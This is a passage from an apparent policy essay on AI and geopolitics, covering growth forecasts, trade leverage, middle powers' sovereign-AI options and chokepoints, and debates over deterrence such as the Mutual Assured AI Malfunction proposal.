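Faster AI research would make a country dominant only if it also made the economy grow much faster. Most economists doubt it will. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, successful forecasters and the public. The median respondent in each group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in typical official and private medium-term forecasts.

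The economists also expected growth of only 3.5% a year even if AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. They attributed their more general forecasts to slow adoption, an ageing population, possible infrastructure shortages and the long delays that have followed earlier general-purpose technologies.

Karger and colleagues review published estimates that vary much more widely. Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while the OECD estimates 0.4 to 1.3 points in countries where AI can affect many jobs. Korinek modelled an economy with AGI in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compared an economy whose AI could replace workers with one whose AI could only assist them, and found that the first grew 3.8 percentage points faster on average.

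To see what these estimates would mean for a race, suppose that two economies start at the same size and only the leader benefits from AI. The follower grows by 2% a year.

| Source of the estimate | Leader's growth | Leader's size after 20 years, compared with the follower |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2.07% | 1.01 times |
| OECD, highest estimate | 3.3% | 1.3 times |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 1.3 times |
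| Sytsma's average for AI that replaces workers | 5.8% | 2.1 times |
| Korinek's AGI model | 18% | 18 times |
| Needed for a hundredfold gap | About 28% | 100 times |

The comparison is rough, because some of these figures measure productivity rather than total output. It also exaggerates the likely gap, since the follower would surely use some AI too. But it shows that, under the lower estimates, the follower would be somewhat poorer than the leader but nowhere near powerless.

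Most of the difference between these estimates comes from their assumptions about whether AI can replace people completely. In RAND's main model, AI can do every job, so a shortage of workers never limits growth. If some necessary tasks still require people, those tasks can limit growth across the whole economy. Sytsma examined a version in which AI replaces people only partly, and found that partial replacement changes how quickly a lead turns into higher income but does not rule out a decisive advantage.

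In the survey, Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive, so faster progress in AI probably would not settle the argument by itself. The economists are forecasting an economy without precedent, so their estimates may be too low. A better warning sign of economic dominance than faster AI progress would be a country whose output, or at least supply of robots and power stations, began to grow much faster than everyone else's.

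Sytsma's model has other limits that could change the result. It does not explicitly include trade in goods and services, which might help a follower grow or might discourage it from building its own industries. It also assumes that catching up gets no easier for a follower as the gap widens. If it did get easier, a gap that grows without limit in the model could settle at a fixed size, though Sytsma thinks it might still be very large.

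### What leverage would an enormous economy give?

A decisive economic advantage would change the leader's bargaining position mainly by reducing what it would lose by refusing to trade. Sytsma says that such an advantage does not mean the leader can force other countries to obey.

Suppose trade between two countries makes each better off by 10 units a year, and the follower's income stays at 100 while the leader's grows.

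| Leader's income | Leader's loss if trade stops | Follower's loss if trade stops |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 500 | 2% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The leader's threat to stop trading becomes much easier to believe, because stopping would hardly hurt it. Hirschman described the same imbalance between Germany and Bulgaria. But however rich the leader gets, the follower's loss would rise only if it came to depend on things that only the leader could make, such as its most advanced AI, robots or medicines. A country that could produce its own food, energy and adequate AI might be a hundred times poorer than the leader and still have little reason to give in.

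But building such alternatives would become harder. If the leader had a hundred times the follower's income and spent 10% of it on AI hardware, that spending would be ten times the follower's entire income every year. The follower could not hope to match the leader's technology, although it might be able to copy older versions.

The leader could also pay for what it wanted. One per cent of its income would equal everything the follower produced in a year, so it could offer to build another country's power stations or pay off its debts in return for minerals, military bases or votes. Many poorer countries might accept gladly. This would give the leader influence without threats, as in the trades Wagner described. But a country that spent the money on services only the leader could provide would be easier to threaten later.

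Davidson argues that a leader would have a strong bargaining position even if it never stopped trading. Because it could do without any particular deal, it could accept only those that preserved its lead. It might sell other countries finished robots, for example, but refuse to sell the machines that make them. Those countries would grow richer through trade while becoming more dependent on the leader.

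The leader would achieve lasting economic dominance only after it no longer needed foreign factories and materials. Until then, its suppliers could demand a lot in return for their help. Davidson has pointed out that ASML could turn away the first company to develop superhuman AI and wait six months to work with its competitor. Governments could also tax the new factories on their territory. An ally or a mineral producer would therefore have the most bargaining power while the leader was still building its new economy.

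If the United States led in AI, it would probably need more from abroad during this period than China would if it led, because China is already ahead in refining metals and in factory robots. Chipmaking equipment is the exception. If China also obtained a reliable supply of advanced chips, it could threaten to stop trading, and carrying out the threat would do less harm to its own economy.

A country whose economy was a hundred times larger than a nuclear power's might still be unable to dictate to it. Sam Winter-Levy, one of the Carnegie researchers, pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either. Davidson replied that a country with such a large economic lead would probably also develop technology that could destroy an opponent's nuclear forces. Until it did,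 it could punish a nuclear-armed rival severely for refusing a demand, but the rival would be unlikely to give up anything it considered essential to its survival.

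## What can a country that has fallen behind do?

A country that has fallen behind in AI can prepare for a cut-off, bargain for access, or make a cut-off damaging to the leader. Middle powers, which have real resources but cannot match the United States or China in frontier AI, can build a modest fallback and do some bargaining. A rival great power can also build substitutes, retaliate, steal what it lacks, or threaten to sabotage the leader's projects.

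### What middle powers are buying

Governments have so far spent mostly on hardware. The Washington think tank CNAS, in *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), counted 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries by mid-2026. Data centres and other infrastructure made up 80% of the projects launched in the first half of the year. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. Outside the ten biggest spenders, few governments have announced more than a few hundred million dollars, and even these totals include planned spending.

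The main options differ enormously in cost. The delays below are rough estimates.

| Option | Cost | Delay | Threat it answers | What the country still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic data centre running open-weight models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | One to four years | Sudden loss of a hosted model | Foreign chips and new models |
| Nationally built frontier model | $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027, plus data centres | Several years, then constant renewal | Loss of the best models | Foreign chips |
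| Joint frontier project | About $500 billion over four years | Several years | Loss of the best models | Foreign chips and the other members |
| Guaranteed access | Little money, but political concessions | Months | A cut-off without warning or reasons | The leader's word |
| A chokepoint of its own | Tens of billions of dollars for technology like ASML's | Ten years or more | Deliberate coercion | Foreign parts and customers |

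### A fallback at home

The cheapest protection against an order like the one in June 2026 is to run a good open-weight model on machines the country controls. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a system for government and essential services would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. They advise governments to practise switching to it and to store the weights themselves, because a foreign government could block the service that distributes them. Organisations should also use at least two suppliers, preferably under different governments. That June, President Trump also told American security agencies to use models from a range of suppliers and keep control of their own systems.

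Power is often the main cause of delay. The Economist puts the average wait for a grid connection at two years in the United States, three in Britain and India, and about three and a half in South Korea and Germany. A small system could go into an existing building sooner.

But a domestic data centre does not make a country independent. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks, and about half of all national infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed American partner. Abu Dhabi, for example, spent $3.54 billion on a "sovereign" AI cloud that the American company Oracle operates with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. The United States could order Oracle to stop running the cloud, or Nvidia to stop selling replacement chips for it. CNAS concludes that such projects only move a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another.

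Moving from a foreign-hosted model to a domestic data centre can be worthwhile even if the chips are imported, because a chip embargo takes effect much more slowly than an order to switch off a hosted model. If a data centre had to retire a fifth of its original chips each year and could buy no more, it would still have 80% of them after one year and 40% after three. That would give the country time to negotiate or find another supplier, but only if a local organisation could run the data centre without foreign help.

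Data centres are also easy to find and hard to move. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes Iranian drones hitting Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates during the war that began in February. A government whose fallback depends on one building has replaced a political risk with a military one, so it should keep copies elsewhere.

### Building frontier models, alone or together

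Few middle powers could afford to stay at the frontier alone. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by about 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, a country that trained one model a year, starting with a $1 billion model, would spend about $23 billion over four years. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) puts the budget of India's whole national AI programme at about $1.14 billion. Growth in training costs may be slowing as power and data run short, but the leaders also have experience that other countries cannot buy quickly.

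Countries can train weaker models for much less money. A group led by the South Korean company SK Telecom trained a model with 519 billion parameters in about 73 days, using at most 1,536 Nvidia chips, while a modern frontier cluster has about 100,000. CNAS finds that all such national models are far behind the frontier, but some are good enough for particular jobs. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Switzerland's national model, Apertus, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model did this better than one of Meta's models. Such projects protect private data and train engineers, but they would not replace the best American models in cyber defence or research.

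Several middle powers could share the cost of a frontier model. Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told the interviewer Tom Reed that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years. ECFR's *Capability club* suggests the European Union, Britain, Japan, India, South Korea, Canada and Australia as members of such a group. Each year's share of the cost would be roughly a third of one per cent of their combined annual output, which they could afford if they considered AI as important as defence.

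Agreeing on how to spend the money would be harder. Supporters often point to Airbus, the European planemaker, as Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* does, but Airbus took more than 30 years to deliver more aircraft in a year than Boeing. An airliner also sells for decades, while a frontier model can fall behind in months. Members would have to decide quickly where to put the data centres, who could use the best models and what to do if Washington objected. They would still need American chips. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, argued in July that middle powers have no coherent basis for working together, according to GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?*. His government benefits if they don't try, but his objection is hard to dismiss because their relations with China and the United States differ.

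The European Union's current plan is smaller. The EU hopes to raise €200 billion for AI, including money for four or five data centres with about 100,000 chips each. SpaceX's Colossus 2 already has about 550,000. Sharing computing power could give members a much better fallback without requiring them to agree on a single frontier model.

### What makes a promise of access credible?

A government can negotiate for access much faster than it can build an alternative. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend agreements like those that protect energy and defence supplies, with published reasons for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and a remedy if the supplier breaks the agreement. In return, the government may have to make a foreign-policy concession, such as the limits on cooperation with China that the United Arab Emirates accepted.

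The leader may later want to break the agreement even if relations stay friendly. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* names distillation, misuse and a shortage of computing power as reasons for American companies and officials to favour trusted or domestic buyers. An ally should therefore trust a promise only if breaking it would leave the leader worse off than keeping it.

A country could raise that cost by letting AI developers build data centres there in exchange for access to their models. The Economist suggests that developers might promise such a country the same models that American customers get. The developer would then have expensive property to lose in a dispute. But a company's promise cannot bind its government, as Anthropic's customers learned in June. The US government would have to make the promise itself, preferably in a law or treaty that a later president could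 not quickly cancel.

Leicht argues in *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* that an ally's access to AI is more secure if it contributes something the great power needs. Forethought similarly proposes that democracies help the United States compete with China in return for frontier AI, but concedes that it would be hard to guarantee that they would get it. Their help would protect them only while they could withdraw it. An ally that hands over all its data or completes a factory before receiving access has given up most of its bargaining power.

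An ally would be safest if it did not need the leader's continued consent to use its AI. The leader could, for example, put a copy of a model's weights on the ally's own secure servers. American companies would probably refuse to do this with their best models for fear of theft, but they might agree to it for older ones.

Middle powers can also gain from AI without controlling it. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that these countries can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their economies and public services. The Economist adds that large foreign customers give American AI companies a reason to lobby against restrictions. But adoption also makes American models harder to give up. If every hospital and factory relies on them, Washington can do more harm by threatening to cut off access. Governments can limit this danger by expanding the fallback as they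 adopt more AI.

### Is a chokepoint worth having?

Winter-Levy and colleagues at Carnegie give middle powers different advice for each of their four possible worlds, but they recommend seeking chokepoints in almost all of them. They think the leverage from chokepoints would be most valuable where AI threatened middle powers most, as in Chokepoint World. They cite Taiwan, which began investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s and would be worse off today if it had not.

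Taiwan's example also shows how long this takes. Vietnam wants to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1% to 8% in ten years, according to the Bennett School (2026). Even an 8% share would leave customers with many other suppliers. A government starting today would also have to guess which part of the supply chain will matter in the 2030s.

Owning a chokepoint may bring less influence than it seems to. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, who previously led policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed former American and Dutch officials about the negotiations over ASML between 2022 and 2024. The Netherlands restricted sales of some older lithography machines to China in 2023, and the interviews suggest that it would not have acted then without American pressure.

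The Dutch did seem to win some time. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, partly because the Netherlands granted new export licences. But the two governments had agreed on the timetable in advance, and the Netherlands revoked some of the licences in January 2024 after American complaints. The United States could also have applied its own law to ASML's exports much earlier. None of the former American officials said that fear of Dutch retaliation had stopped them. Most wanted to protect relations with allies, which is a weaker safeguard than fear of retaliation because another administration may care less about those relations.

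Dylan concludes that a middle power has leverage only if it controls something irreplaceable, would lose less than the leader if supplies stopped, and could withstand retaliation. ASML fails the last two conditions, partly because a subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for its most advanced machines.

This is good evidence that ASML did not help the Netherlands resist a demand about China, but ASML might still deter Washington from cutting the Dutch off from AI. A threat to delay machine deliveries in response to a cut-off would be more credible than a threat to protect sales to China, because the Netherlands would have more at stake. The Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan could make a stronger threat together, since each supplies something that the others' customers need.

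Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that a country may be able to use a chokepoint as leverage only once before its customers find other suppliers. A country that already has a chokepoint should therefore protect it and use it only in emergencies. Most other countries would gain protection much sooner from a fallback and an access agreement than from trying to build a chokepoint.

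### How a rival great power can catch up or hit back

A rival great power has more options because it can spend more, retaliate harder and survive longer without the leader's products. China is already replacing American chips with its own, though it still makes far fewer. If China led in AI, the United States would have to learn to make the magnets, batteries and robots that it now buys.

A country that has fallen behind can copy older AI abilities much more easily as time passes. Better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, according to research that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. After two years, a follower would need only an eighth as much computing power to match what the leader could do at the start. The follower could probably build last year's model, but the leader would have a better one by then.

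Retaliation can win more time, as China's rare-earth controls did in 2025. The United States could reply to a Chinese lead by restricting access to finance or to parts for chipmaking machines. These threats work best early, while the leader still needs foreign supplies to build its data centres and factories. In RAND's simulations, restrictions imposed after the leader had become five times richer rarely stopped a lead in self-accelerating AI.

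The follower can also steal model weights. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some analysts think this would make any AI lead short-lived. But one theft provides only one model, and the leader would probably improve its security afterwards. Spying may also reassure the follower, because a government that knows what its rival has built is less likely to imagine something worse. If the leader's security became almost perfect, the follower could no longer get either the technology or the reassurance.

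### Threatening to disable the leader's projects

A country that cannot catch up might try to stop the leader instead. The best-known proposal of this kind is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect that if one state tried to use superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every mental task) to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

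The sabotage could start with hidden interference, such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, the rival could launch open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Each state would know that the others could do this, so none would rush to build superintelligence. The threat is meant to prevent an irreversible lead, so it would be much less believable as a response to ordinary commercial success.

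Iran's drone strikes showed that physical attack is possible. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) also lists electricity, water, chips, training data and skilled workers as possible targets. A rival might do more damage by destroying equipment that takes years to replace than by hitting the most advanced computers.

Critics doubt that states would know when to act. The plan depends on rivals seeing one another's progress, and *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues admit. METR's study of Anthropic supports this objection, because even researchers with access to the company's internal data could give only a wide range for its speed of progress. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less, so it might miss a real breakthrough or attack because it wrongly believed one had happened.

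Better defences could make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if AI companies learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, a rival could carry out its threat only with missiles. The rival would then have to choose between accepting the leader's advance and starting a war. Spreading AI projects across many sites would also make them harder to disable with a single attack.

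Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival gained an overwhelming lead. They argue that the temptation to sabotage exists whether or not anyone approves of it, so governments should agree on measures that make it less dangerous. This is a good reason for the United States and China to discuss which actions each would find intolerable, but it does not show that threats of sabotage would be stable, especially if neither side could tell how close the other was to such a lead.

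### Why fear of permanent defeat is dangerous

Copeland's theory that dependence can encourage war once a country expects to lose its trade helps explain why a follower might take risks it would otherwise avoid. The expected value of peaceful trade to that country is

p × gains from trade − (1 − p) × cost of losing it

where p is the probability that trade continues. Suppose a country gains 10 from trade and would lose 20 if the other side cut it off. If p is 90%, peaceful trade is worth 7. If p falls to 50%, it is worth −5. A confrontation with an expected value of −3 would be foolish in the first case but tempting in the second, although the country's present trade has not changed.

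Japan's decision to attack in 1941 fits Copeland's theory, but in other cases it is hard to prove what leaders expected, or that trade mattered more than territory or ideology. The theory is therefore more useful for warning about dangerous conditions than for predicting a particular war.

The problem is worse if a country expects to stay behind permanently. Suppose a country that falls behind loses 5 units a year, and it values each future year 5% less than the one before. In today's terms, it would lose about 22 units over five years, but about 100 if it never caught up. Its leaders might accept losing 60 units in a confrontation to avoid the permanent loss, but not to avoid the five-year one. They might also act early, before the leading country became too strong to stop.

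Nuclear deterrence normally discourages such gambles. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the smallest prize that would justify a nuclear first strike as

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

where I is the cost of attacking, D is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons first. If I is 10, D is 1,000 and π is 50%, the prize would have to be worth 1,020. A state that can survive an attack and strike back therefore gives its enemy a strong reason to wait. The paper argues that waiting would offer no such safety in a race to artificial general intelligence, because the loser would be completely dominated and unable to retaliate.

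China and the United States would keep their nuclear weapons even if they fell behind in AI, so losing the race would not leave either defenceless in the near future. But the country behind might fear that the country ahead would soon learn to find its submarines or block its missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear could make political leaders quick to attack in a crisis. AI progress is also harder to measure than a missile stockpile, so both governments might think they could win, or the one behind might think it had less time than it did.

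These dangers come from what the follower expects, so boasts about global dominance could do harm even if dominance is impossible. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If American leaders convinced China that second place meant permanent defeat, they might push it into racing.

### Restraint that would help the leader

A country that leads in AI has selfish reasons to reassure its customers and its rival. CNAS argues that no country, not even a close American ally, will accept complete dependence on American AI. It advises Washington to make access to that AI more predictable and help partners build their own capabilities with American technology. The United States would lose some freedom to make threats, but its allies would have less reason to buy Chinese systems or design American parts out of their own products.

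As an easy first step, the government could publish a list of the dangerous abilities that would justify a restriction, explain how it tests for them and apply the same rules to every developer. Woodward and Rogoyski also suggest letting allied cyber-defence agencies and hospitals keep access when the leader cuts off the general public. This would require identity checks. Because those checks would also make it easier to cut off a single country, allies would need binding limits on how Washington could use them.

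The leader would have to offer its main rival something different, because neither expects to share its best AI. It could promise not to use AI to disable the rival's nuclear deterrent, even if the balance of economic power changed. This promise would be easier to keep than one to preserve the whole balance of power, which depends on growth that no government fully controls. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses building devices into AI chips that could prove to outsiders that such limits were being kept. But the devices would have to resist tampering by the state that owned the chips, and the rival would have to believe that there were no secret data centres using chips without them.

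A guarantee to allies would probably need an exception for emergencies, since a new model might turn out to be dangerous after its release. Washington could limit the exception to 30 days and promise to consult allies before extending it. Under that rule, it could still have issued the June order, which lasted 18 days, but foreign customers would have known from the start when the restriction would end unless extended.
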